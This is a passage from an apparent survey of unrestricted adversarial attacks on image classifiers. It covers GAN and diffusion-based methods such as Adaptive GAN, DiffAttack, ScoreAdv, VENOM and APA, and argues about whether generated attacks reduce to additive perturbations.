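Tsai's attack, Adaptive GAN, is a class-conditional GAN with one extra objective. The generator takes in random noise z, the class c that people should see and the class t that the classifier should report. It outputs a finished image x'. The classifier under attack stays fixed and supplies gradients. The generator G and the discriminator D then play the usual game with an added attack loss:

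min over G, max over D: L_cGAN + α · L_attack

L_attack = (1/N) · Σ I(f(x') ≠ t) · J(f(x'), t)

Here f is the classifier, N is the number of images in the batch, and J is the cross-entropy, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability that f gives to class t. The factor I is a mask that equals 1 while f gives a label other than t, and 0 once the label is t.

Suppose the classifier gives the target class probabilities of 0.14, 0.30, 0.67 and 0.90 on a batch of four images. The cross-entropies are about 2.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The last two images already fool the classifier, so the mask removes their terms from the sum and the loss is (2.0 + 1.2)/4 = 0.8. Without the mask it would be 0.925. The extra 0.125 comes from those two images, and the generator can lower it only by making the classifier more confident in its mistake.

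Tsai trained the generator with and without the mask to produce 1s and 7s that the classifier would classify as 2s. Without the mask, the digits grew spots at the head and tail and took on strange shapes between the two classes. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training kept raising the classifier's confidence in "2", which can be done by making the digit look more like a 2. The discriminator counteracts this by penalizing 7s with extra spots, but the weight α limits how strongly. With the mask, the generator stops changing a digit to fool the classifier as soon as the label flips. AdvGAN's misclassification term switches off in the same way.

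Tsai tested the attack on the MNIST Challenge, the public contest built around Mądry's robust network. Adaptive GAN succeeded 64.20% of the time, compared with 10.38% for the best perturbation attack in Tsai's comparison, PGD with 100 steps and 50 random restarts. Tsai calls the comparison somewhat unfair because only the perturbation attacks were held to the challenge's limit of 0.3 on each pixel change. The limit cannot apply to Adaptive GAN because its images are not made by changing an original.

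PGD also had the easier task, since it needed only a wrong label, while Adaptive GAN had to produce a chosen one. A more serious doubt is whether the generated digits look to people like the intended class. Tsai printed 100 for readers to judge but did not report how many of them people would assign to that class. If a digit meant to be a 7 looks like a 2, the classifier is right to call it a 2, but the attack still counts as a success.

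For CIFAR-10, Tsai took a GAN that already generated ordinary images and retrained it with the attack loss. Two passes through the training data were enough to lower the classifier's accuracy by 12%. The final success rate was 61.90%, compared with 52.94% for PGD with 20 steps, again without a budget. Tsai admits that some of these images are less convincing than perturbed photographs and attributes this to the original GAN, because retraining changes its output only slightly.

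### Song and colleagues: searching the generator's input

Song and colleagues leave the generator as it is and search for inputs that make it produce adversarial images. They first train an auxiliary-classifier GAN on ordinary images. Its generator G takes noise z and a class y, and an additional classifier c learns to name the class of both real and generated images. To attack a separate classifier f, they draw a random code z⁰ and look for a code z that minimises the sum of three terms:

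L₀ = −log f(y_target | G(z, y_source))

L₁ = (1/m) · Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)

L₂ = −log c(y_source | G(z, y_source))

with weights on the last two. The first term falls as f becomes more confident in the wrong class, and L₂ falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident in the intended one. A good solution is therefore an image on which the two classifiers disagree. L₁ penalises each of the code's m numbers for moving more than ε from its starting value. If ε is 0.1, a number that moves by 0.05 costs nothing and one that moves by 0.3 adds 0.2 to the sum. This resembles a norm budget, but it applies to the code, and its purpose is variety: without it, the search might arrive at the same image for a class every time.

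Song and colleagues then had people judge whether the images were valid. They showed each image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker chose a label or clicked "N/A" if the image looked illegitimate or fitted no class, and the majority's choice became the true label. On real MNIST digits, the majority agreed with the official label 99.6% of the time, so the procedure adds few errors.

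The table shows the resulting success rates alongside those of perturbation attacks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CelebA contains celebrity faces, which the classifier labeled as female or male.

| Classifier under attack | Perturbation attacks | Latent search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first certified defence | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| MNIST, second certified defence | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |
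| MNIST, Mądry's network | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN, adversarially trained | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| CelebA, adversarially trained | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The limits in the first two rows are mathematical guarantees that cover every perturbation of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Song and colleagues note that their attack does not break these defences, because the guarantees do not cover their images. In the last three rows, the latent search had to make the classifier give a chosen label, while the perturbation attacks only had to make it give any wrong label.

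Song and colleagues kept only images that fooled the classifier, so the rates for the certified defences measure how often the generator produced an image that people assigned to the intended class. That share was 86.6%, but it varies widely between digits. For images meant as 1s, it was only 48.3% for one defence and 57.3% for the other. Without human checks, about half of these images would have been wrongly counted as successful attacks.

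A perturbation attack could also beat a certified defence by using a larger budget. When Song and colleagues raised PGD's budget to 0.31, it succeeded 86.0% of the time against the first defence, about as often as their own attack. They then showed people an adversarial digit beside a real one and asked which was synthetic. People picked out the PGD digit 92.9% of the time and the generated digit 76.8% of the time. Against the second defence, the figures were 87.6% and 78.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the generated digits were harder to spot, but people still usually spotted them.

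The images transferred only moderately to other classifiers. Song and colleagues tested the images that had fooled Mądry's network and that people had accepted on five other MNIST classifiers, which mislabelled between 5% and 23% of them. In a second version of the attack, the search also adds a bounded perturbation to the generated image. This raised the highest transfer rate to 37%, although the perturbation budget of 0.3 is as large as in the MNIST Challenge.

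### How diffusion models generate

GANs work well on digits and faces but less well on the thousand classes of ImageNet, and researchers have largely replaced them with diffusion models for this kind of attack. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogues eighteen papers on diffusion-based attacks against image classifiers.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, random noise n is mixed into a real image x₀ in varying amounts:

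xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · n

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises, so the image gradually disappears. The network receives xₜ and t and has to predict n. For example, if a pixel has value 0.6, the noise is 0.5 and aₜ = 0.64, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.78. If the network correctly predicts 0.5, subtracting 0.6 × 0.5 and dividing by 0.8 recovers 0.6. If it predicts 0.4, the estimate is 0.675.

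To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, where any estimate of the clean image is poor. It therefore takes only a small step towards the network's estimate, runs the network again at the lower noise level, and repeats this until no noise remains. The early steps settle the layout and the later ones fill in detail. The network can also take a class label or a text prompt as an extra input to steer the result. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in many of these attacks, runs this process on a latent code and decodes it into an image at the end.

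Unlike some samplers, DDIM doesn't add fresh noise at every step, so the same starting noise always gives the same image. DDIM can also run approximately in reverse. This inversion turns a photograph into a noisy code that denoises back to nearly the same photograph, and an attacker can then alter that code.

### DiffAttack: altering the code of a photograph

DiffAttack, by Chen and colleagues, uses inversion this way. It sets Stable Diffusion to generate in 20 steps and inverts a photograph through only the last five. It then adjusts the resulting code over 30 iterations, each time denoising it, decoding it and passing the image to a surrogate classifier. The loss again has three parts.

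One part of DiffAttack's objective rewards the surrogate's error on the true class. A second part attacks the diffusion model itself, Stable Diffusion, by minimising the variance of its cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each word of the prompt is tied to each region of the image. With the prompt "panda", the map is normally bright over the panda, and minimising the variance spreads the attention evenly over the picture. Chen and colleagues reason that a model trained on so many captioned images has learned to recognise objects, so a change that disrupts its recognition may cause errors in other classifiers too.

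The third part preserves the image's structure, which self-attention maps capture by recording which regions resemble one another. DiffAttack keeps an unaltered copy of the code and penalises the squared difference between its self-attention maps and those of the altered code.

The number of inverted steps controls how much the picture can change. A code inverted further is closer to pure noise, so altering it affects the layout as well as the detail. Chen and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of images with those of real photographs. A lower FID means a closer match. The unaltered photographs scored 57.8. Cutting the inversion from ten steps to five lowered the attack's FID from 97.9 to 66.7, and the techniques that preserve structure lowered it further, to 62.3.

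The tests of DiffAttack used the ImageNet-Compatible set, 1,000 photographs from an earlier attack contest, and eleven networks of three types: convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-Mixers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack lowered the other ten networks' average accuracy from 89.4% to 39.2%. The strongest additive attack in the comparison, S²I-FGSM, which varies the frequencies in the image while it computes the perturbation, lowered it to 40.9%. The difference in FID was larger, with 62.6 for DiffAttack and 79.8 for S²I-FGSM. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, however, the momentum attack of 2017 did better, lowering accuracy to 60.6%, compared with 65.4% for DiffAttack.

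Tests with parts of DiffAttack's loss removed suggest that confusing the diffusion model contributes little. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, adding the cross-attention term meant to do this lowered the other networks' accuracy from 66.5% to 65.4%. Supplying the class name as a prompt had already lowered it by 3.5 points. DiffAttack also fails slightly more often than additive attacks against the surrogate itself. ResNet-50 still labelled 3.7% of DiffAttack's images correctly, but none of the images from the additive attacks, except for one attack tuned for invisibility.

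### ScoreAdv and VENOM: steering each denoising step

DiffAttack repeatedly generates a whole image and then revises its code. An attacker can also intervene while the image is forming. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, let the diffusion model take an ordinary denoising step towards the class that people should see, and then push the result towards the class that the classifier should report:

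x̃ₜ₋₁ = x̄ₜ₋₁ + σₜ² · s · ∇log f(y_target | x̄ₜ₋₁)

Here x̄ₜ₋₁ is the image after the ordinary step, and s, set to 0.3, is the strength of the push. The factor σₜ² is the variance of the noise at that step, so the pushes shrink as the image becomes less noisy.

The three-pixel classifier shows why denoising helps. Suppose all natural images have the form (z, 1 − z, 0.5), as the decoder's outputs did, and a denoising step moves any image to the nearest natural one. The attack starts at (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), where the score is 0.5. Each push is 0.016 times (−2, 3, −1), the direction that lowers the score fastest.

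| Round | After the push | After denoising | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.568, 0.448, 0.484) | (0.56, 0.44, 0.50) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.528, 0.488, 0.484) | (0.52, 0.48, 0.50) | 0.1 |
| 3 | (0.488, 0.528, 0.484) | (0.48, 0.52, 0.50) | −0.1 |

Every push darkens the third pixel, and every denoising step restores it because no natural image has that pixel darkened. The changes to the first two pixels remain and add up until the label changes. A real diffusion model only approximates the distribution of natural images, so a strong enough push can change the image in ways that denoising can't undo.

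ScoreAdv can generate an image from noise alone or with a reference photograph. With a photograph, it computes a saliency map, which marks the regions that matter most to the classifier's decision, and blends those regions of the photograph into the image at each step of generation. When the image is finished, ScoreAdv uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the starting noise and generates again, three times in all.

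Huang and Tang used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one for each class, and ten target networks. These are their results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Average on nine other networks | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.4% | 23.8% | 72.7 |
| S²I-FGSM | 95.7% | 28.2% | 51.0 |
| DiffAttack | 87.0% | 45.6% | 48.6 |
| ScoreAdv | 97.6% | 51.2% | 44.9 |

DiffAttack leads S²I-FGSM by 17 points in Huang and Tang's experiment, but the two were less than two points apart in DiffAttack's own tests. The target networks differ somewhat, and Huang and Tang describe their experiment as targeted, whereas DiffAttack was designed to cause any error. Whatever the reason, the advantage of a diffusion attack over an additive one seems to depend heavily on who sets up the comparison.

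*VENOM* also steers each step, but lets the user describe the picture in words. It runs Stable Diffusion from pure noise or from an inverted photograph. It averages each new gradient with earlier ones, much as the momentum attack does, so that a single erratic gradient can't distort the image. It stops pushing once the forming image fools the classifier, and starts again if further denoising restores the correct label. After two complete failures, it pushes at every step.

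The switch works on a single image, but like Tsai's mask in training, it removes any reward for making the image more extreme once the attack has succeeded. With momentum but no switch, the images had an FID of 32.5 and fooled ResNet-50 99.8% of the time. Adding the switch greatly improved quality, lowering the FID to 14.5, and the success rate was 99.2%. These FIDs measure the images against clean ones generated by the same model, so they can't be compared with those in the table above.

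The 99.2% comes from 2,330 images generated from noise. These images fooled networks not used in the attack much less often, with rates ranging from 35.0% for a vision transformer to 50.8% for an MLP-Mixer. When the attack started from the ImageNet-Compatible photographs, the targeted version succeeded 98.7% of the time on ResNet-50 but only 17.2% of the time on the transformer. The untargeted version reached 40.6% on the transformer, below DiffAttack's 50.4%.

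### Adversary Preferences Alignment: appearance first, attack second

All these attacks have to balance the image's appearance against success in fooling the classifier. If a single loss combines both aims, the optimiser can lower the total by making the image look worse in exchange for a stronger attack. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* calls this reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. Its attack, APA, optimises for the two aims one after the other.

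In the first stage, APA fits the diffusion model to the photograph. It adds a small set of trainable weights, known as LoRA, and trains them to predict the noise in noisy copies of that one image, leaving the model's original weights unchanged. After this training, the model tends to reproduce the photograph even when someone disturbs the code, whereas before, slight noise in the code could produce a different picture.

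The second stage attacks a surrogate classifier without regard to appearance. APA inverts the photograph and changes the resulting code in signed steps with momentum, the way Dong and colleagues' additive attack changes pixels. It takes ten steps of 0.04 and limits the total change in each number of the code to 0.4, which is a maximum-norm budget on the code instead of the image. APA also uses the classifier's gradient to guide the last ten denoising steps, so it combines DiffAttack's approach with ScoreAdv's.

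A partly generated image is too noisy for an ordinary classifier to classify well. APA therefore gives the surrogate an estimate of the finished image, mixed with the original photograph. The photograph has the most weight early on, when the estimate is worst. To avoid overfitting to the surrogate, APA also averages the gradient over estimates from different steps, each randomly resized, padded or brightened.

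The tests used the ImageNet-Compatible set again, with six convolutional networks and four transformers as targets. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the full version of APA fooled the other nine networks 88.0% of the time on average. A faster version, which approximates the gradient through the denoising steps, reached 75.3%. ACA, an earlier attack that optimises the code in one stage, reached 59.5%. The networks mislabelled 6.8% of the unaltered photographs.

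APA's images were also closer to the originals than ACA's, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.69 against 0.61, where 1 means identical. The comparison supports the two-stage design, as does a test of a one-stage version of APA, in which weighting similarity more heavily improved the images but weakened the attack. APA still has this trade-off, however. When it alters the text prompt's internal representation instead of the image code, SSIM rises to 0.82 but the average success on other networks falls to 62.1%.

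The first stage alone gives an SSIM of only 0.85, even with no attack, because passing a photograph through a diffusion model changes it. Some of the visible difference in these attacks therefore comes from using the model, not from the attack itself.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, attack the target without a surrogate. Their method inverts the photograph into a latent code, then tries small changes to the code after each denoising step and queries the target for its class probabilities. With 720 queries per image, it reduced the average accuracy of eleven networks to 12.1%, with an FID of 59.6, compared with 17.7% and 72.0 for the full version of APA. Unlike APA, it needs repeated access to those probabilities, and many deployed systems return only a label or limit the number of queries. The result suggests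 that much of the damage to the pictures came from trying to fool networks the attacker couldn't query.

### What guarantees the true label?

An image generated from noise has no original to take its label from, and the generator may not produce the class the attacker requested.

*VENOM* used Stable Diffusion to generate images of the ImageNet classes without any attack, and ResNet-50 gave the requested label to only 40% of them. Some class names are ambiguous, because a "drake" may be a duck or a dragon, and a "black widow" may be a spider or a film character. After the troublesome names were discarded, 466 of the 1,000 classes remained, and the share of images given the requested label rose to 72%. If the transfer rates of 35% to 51% count any wrong label, a good part of them may come from errors that would occur without the attack.

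The filter has its own weakness, because it relied on the network under attack to decide which images were valid. A class was kept if ResNet-50 recognised the generated image. When ResNet-50's label doesn't match the prompt, the label alone doesn't show whether the image or the classifier is wrong.

The same tests included rival attacks that generate from noise. VENOM's developers judged nearly half the images from two of them, SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser, to be invalid, and they attribute the high transfer rates of such attacks to these failures. They conclude that a fair comparison on unseen networks is impossible unless people remove the corrupted images by hand. This also casts doubt on VENOM's own transfer figures.

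Generating an adversarial image and a clean one from the same starting noise helps separate the two kinds of error. *VENOM* uses such pairs to measure image quality, and *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* uses them so that any difference between the two images can be attributed to the attack. If the clean image is already a bad picture of its class, the generator is at fault. If the clean image is good, the source of the error is still uncertain, because the attack may have changed what the adversarial image shows.

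A second classifier, such as the one in the latent search of Song and colleagues, is an easy check. They hoped its mistakes would be largely unrelated to those of the classifier under attack. Wang and colleagues object that its agreement doesn't ensure that an image looks real to people. The search optimises against both classifiers at once, so it may find images that exploit flaws in both. Song and colleagues' results support this objection, since people rejected about half of the 1s even though every search used the second classifier.

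DiffAttack and APA avoid most of the problem by starting from a labelled photograph. The label carries over only if the picture keeps its subject, and because these attacks don't limit pixel changes, they have to rely on self-attention maps or LoRA training to preserve it. Chen, Cheng and colleagues warn that optimising an attack to transfer between classifiers adds visible features of the target class to the image, much as Tsai's 7s began to turn into 2s. One of their options, which steers the denoising towards the classifier's second choice, has the same side effect at high strength. Their gentler alternative searches close to the original prompt.

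The risk is even clearer in *NatADiff* (2025), which generates images from noise and aims for the boundary between two classes. Its prompt names both the true class and the wrong one. For each classifier, NatADiff's developers manually increased how strongly the classifier steered the image until the attack worked. An image near that boundary may have features of both classes, so people could reasonably disagree about what it shows.

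Human judges remain the most direct way to check what an image shows, though they need to know the subject. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), a clinician compared the altered X-rays with the originals and found the diagnostic content unchanged in a high proportion of cases. An ordinary online worker couldn't have made that check. Song and colleagues chose digits and face classification partly because workers would find them less ambiguous than CIFAR-10 or pictures of clothing. ImageNet is harder still, since workers' votes on whether a generated dog is a Siberian husky or an Alaskan malamute may depend more on how well they know the breeds than on the image.

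## The case that the two are one search set up differently

DiffAttack and APA each turn a photograph x into an image x' without computing a perturbation. Subtracting x from x' gives an array of pixel changes δ, so x' can be written as x + δ. The same is true of any image that a direct attack makes from x, so requiring the output to have the form x + δ excludes no image.

The search can be identical too. Raising one entry of δ by 0.01 has the same effect on the image as raising the matching pixel of x' by 0.01, so the loss has the same gradient with respect to both. The budget ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε is the same restriction as ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε. If one attacker runs PGD on δ, starting at zero, and another runs it on x', starting at x, they produce the same image at every step.

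Other attacks put a more complicated map between the thing they search over and the image, but they still fit one template:

maximise L(T(v)) over the allowed values of v, then output x' = T(v)

Both kinds of attack can be written as a search for a variable v that optimizes L(T(v)), where T turns v into an image and L measures how well the attack is doing. An additive attack uses T(δ) = x + δ, where x is the original image and δ is the perturbation, and a latent search uses a decoder as T. For a trained generator, v is the network's weights, and the search happens during training. On this view, attacks differ in the search variable, the images T can produce, the starting point and the constraint, and storing δ as a separate array is only an implementation detail.

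### How far the sources go

The subtraction follows from the definitions alone. Several papers argue outright for the larger claim, that many attacks are versions of one problem. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, describe attacks as "a search over a parameter space of perturbations", in which adding δ is one option alongside rotating and warping. *Generalizable Adversarial Attacks with Latent Variable Perturbation Modelling* (2019) leaves open how a perturbation and an image combine, with x + δ as the simplest choice. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) brings in generators by defining the allowed images as

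S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

If g(z, x) = x + z, restricting z to a norm ball gives the ordinary norm budget. If g is a trained generator, the same ball maps to altered images that the generator has learned to produce.

Akhtar and colleagues use a still broader definition, which requires only that x' belong to the set of images that people accept as clean. Additive attacks are then a special case, in which a small norm keeps x' inside that set. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this formula is too general to describe any particular attack without a further constraint.

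Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, work the idea out in more detail. They start from a common way to write a targeted attack, which is to minimise c₁·D(x, x') + c₂·f(x'). D is the distance from the original, and f is small when the classifier gives the target label. They turn this sum into a probability:

p(x') ∝ exp(−c₂·f(x')) · exp(−c₁·D(x, x'))

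An image is likely if it fools the classifier and stays close to x. If D is the squared Euclidean distance, the right-hand factor is a bell curve centred on x. Zhang's team replace that factor with a generative model fitted around x and keep the rest of the formula. The norm and the generative model both score how well x' preserves x. A slightly rotated digit scores very low under a narrow bell curve but high under a model trained on rotated copies.

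They also prove that sampling from this distribution matches running Langevin Monte Carlo, a form of gradient descent with added noise, on the original sum. The theorem connects the objectives more closely than the methods, because PGD follows the gradient towards a single high-loss image and doesn't sample.

The methods so far assume one original photograph. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a set of photographs of the same subject, such as one long-eared corgi in several poses. The method fits a generative model to the set and generates new pictures of the subject that fool the classifier. If the set contains only one photograph, the formula reduces to the earlier one, which puts perturbing a photograph and generating a new image on the same scale.

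Moving along that scale does change the attack. The same paper includes a proof that widening the distance distribution brings it closer to the images that fool the classifier, provided that those images lie further from its centre, on average, than its own samples do. A wider distribution should therefore make the attack easier, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the extra images still show the dog.

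### Attacks that fit both descriptions

The attack that Carlini and Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* is a standard perturbation attack, yet it searches over the image itself. They state the problem as finding the smallest δ that gives x + δ the target label while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Then they substitute a new variable w, with one entry for each pixel value:

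δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) − x

Adding x to both sides gives x' = ½(tanh(w) + 1). The optimiser adjusts w, and the photograph x appears in the formula only where the attack measures its distance from x'. Wiyatno and colleagues write the same attack without δ, as a search for x'(w). Someone who sorts attacks by whether they compute δ separately would therefore classify this one differently depending on which paper they read.

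Carlini and Wagner made the substitution to avoid two problems with clipping. Clipping the pixels after every step works poorly with optimisers that use momentum, because it unexpectedly changes the input to the next step. Clipping inside the loss can leave a pixel stuck beyond the limit, where the gradient is zero. The tanh function avoids both problems because it always gives a valid pixel value. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5, w = 1 gives 0.88 and w = 3 gives 0.998.

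The substitution barely affects which images the attack can reach, but it does change how the search moves through them. A small step in w changes a mid-grey pixel about 100 times as much as it changes a pixel at 0.998. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), an article on using neural networks to make pictures, explains that a loss usually has many local optima, and that a change of variable alters how likely the search is to end in each one, even when the objective stays the same. Some choices of variable also limit the search to part of the space of images.

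The substitution can even include the budget. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library, gives a maximum-norm version of the attack. Leaving out a constant that prevents numerical overflow, it sets each pixel to

x' = low + (high − low) · ½(tanh(z) + 1)

where low is the larger of x − ε and 0, and high is the smaller of x + ε and 1. For a pixel of 0.95 and a budget of 0.1, every possible z gives a value between 0.85 and 1. This attack outputs a whole image and stays within an exact budget without computing δ or clipping anything.

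It is just as hard to say whether an attack network adds a perturbation or generates the image directly. Baluja and Fischer define both of their designs, the perturbation network tanh(x + G(x)) and the autoencoder, as a single map from x to x' and train both with the same kind of loss. With small initial weights, G(x) is close to zero, so the perturbation network starts training with a nearly intact image, while the autoencoder has to learn to reconstruct it. Naseer and colleagues clip their generator's output, which keeps it within the same limits as PGD's.

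An attack that uses a normalising flow is even closer to PGD. A flow is a generative model F that can turn any image into a code and back without loss. *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021) encodes a photograph as z = F(x), searches for a change Δz and decodes the result as F⁻¹(z + Δz). With a maximum-norm limit on Δz, the search is PGD applied to the code instead of the pixels, with the same signed steps and clipping. If F left every image unchanged, this would be the ordinary attack. The constraint differs because a box around the code decodes to an irregular region around the photograph, and that region depends on what the photograph shows.

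Attackers can also combine the search variable from one approach with the constraint from the other. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) searches over a latent code, as in direct generation, but keeps a soft limit on pixel changes, as in perturbation attacks.

### Rotations, warps and colour changes

Rotating a photograph also fits the template, with v as the angle, although it uses neither an additive δ nor a generative model. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, an additive attack searches over 3,072 numbers, while a rotation attack searches over one.

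Warping the image falls between adding a perturbation and generating the image directly. A warp has two numbers for each pixel, or 2,048 for an image of 1,024 pixels. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses a flow field, which gives each output pixel a displacement to the point in the original image that supplies its value. If that point falls between pixels, the attack blends the neighbouring values. The attack penalises local distortion in the flow instead of using a pixel norm.

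Suppose four pixels in a row have the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. If the second pixel takes its value from half a pixel to the right, the row becomes 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9. The edge has moved only slightly, but subtracting the original row gives δ = (0, +0.4, 0, 0), far over a typical budget of 0.03. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports that scaling, rotating and shifting the images in the CIFAR-10 test set put every one of them outside the usual norm budgets, although people would see them as very similar to the originals.

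So the δ for a warped image exists, but a search under the usual budget can't reach it. Raising the budget to 0.4 would allow it, but also a great many images that look nothing like the original. Jordan and colleagues conclude that attackers need a different search variable. They also prove that warping and adding noise together can produce images that neither can alone, provided the photograph has both flat and high-contrast areas. In the row of pixels, a warp of up to half a pixel can't change the first value, because its neighbours are also 0.1, and an additive budget of 0.03 can't raise the second value to 0.5. An attacker who uses both can make 0.13, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9.

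Training a network against one attack doesn't necessarily protect it against another that fits the same template, because the training covers only the images that the first attack can reach. On CIFAR-10, Jordan and colleagues found that networks trained to resist either additive or spatial attacks remained vulnerable to the other kind. They allowed additive changes of up to 8 levels per pixel value, rotations of up to 7.5 degrees, shifts of up to 3.2 pixels and warps of up to 1.6 pixels.

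Colour changes restrict the search in another way. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) compares the two rules directly:

additive: (x₁, …, xₙ) → (x₁ + δ₁, …, xₙ + δₙ)

functional: (x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Under the functional rule, two pixels of the same colour must change to the same new colour, whereas an additive attack can lighten one and darken the other. The functional attack can make larger changes, though, because darkening a whole picture evenly is less conspicuous than speckling it. Subtracting the original image from the altered one would again give a δ, with δᵢ = f(xᵢ) − xᵢ, but the differences alone don't show the rule that produced them.

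Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that gradient methods can't reliably find the most damaging rotation and shift, even though three numbers describe both. They contrast this with norm-bounded perturbations, for which Mądry and colleagues had got consistent results with PGD. The choice of search variable therefore affects which algorithm an attacker can use as well as which images the attacker can reach.

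### Where the reduction fails

An attack that generates an image from noise has no original image x to subtract from the result. An analyst could choose one afterwards, such as the nearest training photograph or the clean image that the generator makes from the same noise. Each choice would give the same adversarial image a different δ and norm, and the attack provides no reason to prefer either.

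The reduction works better in the opposite direction. Song and colleagues show how to recover something close to PGD from the version of their attack that adds bounded noise to a generated image:

x' = G(z, y) + ε · tanh(τ)

They replace the trained generator with a list of test photographs of class y, so that z is a position in the list. They then fix z at a randomly chosen photograph and drop the second classifier from the loss. This leaves only τ to search over, and ε · tanh(τ) is a perturbation of at most ε in maximum norm. An additive attack is thus a generator attack whose generator is a list of photographs. The algebra is right, but calling the list a generator stretches the word, since it can't make anything new.

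Starting from a photograph doesn't always rescue the subtraction, because a decoder may be unable to reproduce the photograph even with no attack. Let x̂ be the photograph after encoding and decoding. Then

x' − x = (x' − x̂) + (x̂ − x)

and only x' − x̂ comes from the attack. Suppose a pixel of 100 decodes to 112 and the attack then moves it to 109. Subtraction gives a perturbation of +9, although the attack changed the pixel by −3 and brought it closer to the original. Under a budget of 8, this image would break the limit before the attack had done anything. Additive attacks and normalising flows avoid this problem.

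A δ obtained by subtraction may also be useless on another image. The warp above gave δ = (0, +0.4, 0, 0). Adding this to a flat grey row of 0.5s produces a bright dot of 0.9, whereas applying the warp would change nothing. PGD's perturbations are also specific to one image, unless the attacker computes them for many images at once. But *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) describes a single flow field that an attacker can apply to any image, even though the pixel differences it causes change with each one.

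Sorting attacks by variable, constraint and anchor (the image or images that the result has to resemble) keeps the information that subtraction loses.

| Attack | Search variable | Anchor image | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | δ, or equally x' | A photograph | Exact pixel budget |
| Carlini and Wagner | w, which tanh turns into x' | A photograph | Distance kept as small as possible |
| AdvGAN | Weights of a network that outputs δ | A photograph | Size penalty and realism term; pixel limit in tests |
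| Generator of Naseer and colleagues | Weights of a network that outputs an image | A photograph | Exact pixel budget, by clipping |
| Warp | Displacement of each pixel | A photograph | Penalty on local distortion |
| Normalising flow | Change to the code | A photograph, reproduced exactly | Norm budget on the code |
| DiffAttack | Latent code | A photograph, reproduced approximately | Penalty on changes in structure |
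| Concept-based attack | The image, by sampling | A set of photographs | Probability under a fitted model |
| Latent search of Song and colleagues | Latent code | None | Penalty on moving from a random code; second classifier |
| Adaptive GAN | Weights of a network that outputs an image | None | Discriminator |

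## The same kind of network trained both ways

Any altered photograph can be written as x + δ, the original plus a perturbation, so a network can produce it by outputting either the perturbation or the whole image. If networks that output one of these fool classifiers more often, the likely cause is that this output is easier to learn. Baluja and Fischer came closest to testing this when they trained the same architecture once to output perturbations and once to output whole images. The image version succeeded much more often, but it probably also changed the photographs more.

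### The loss and the reranked target

Baluja and Fischer call their attackers Adversarial Transformation Networks (ATNs). Training adjusts an ATN, g, to lower this loss, added up over the training images:

β · L_X(g(x), x) + L_Y(f(g(x)), r(f(x), t))

L_X measures how far the new image is from the original. L_Y measures how far the classifier's probabilities for the new image are from a list, r, in which the target class t has the highest value. The network is trained to minimize βL_X + L_Y, so the weight β sets how much changes to the image count toward the total loss. Suppose a change adds 20 to L_X and takes 0.15 off L_Y. With β = 0.01, the larger L_X adds 0.2 to the total, which outweighs the 0.15 reduction, so the network learns not to make the change. With β = 0.005, it adds only 0.1, so the network learns to make it.

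The reranking function r builds its list from the classifier's probabilities for the original image. It replaces the target class's probability with α times the largest one and rescales the list so that it adds up to 1. For example, suppose α is 1.5, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third class is the target. The list becomes 0.7, 0.2 and 1.05, which rescales to 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54.

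A simpler list would give the target a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Baluja and Fischer chose reranking to keep distortion low, because the network then only has to outweigh the evidence for the true class rather than remove it. Training needs no labelled images, because the classifier's own output supplies the list.

The same loss trains both designs, the perturbation network tanh(x + G(x)) and the autoencoder that redraws the whole photograph.

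### More change buys more success

The first experiments used MNIST digits and only the autoencoding design. Baluja and Fischer trained three architectures, each with three values of β and all ten target digits. Cutting β from 0.010 to 0.001 weakened the penalty on distortion and raised the average success rate by about 25 to 27 points, from 69.1% to 95.9% for one architecture, from 61.8% to 89.2% for another and from 66.6% to 91.4% for the third. The form of the output stayed the same, but the digits became less faithful to the originals.

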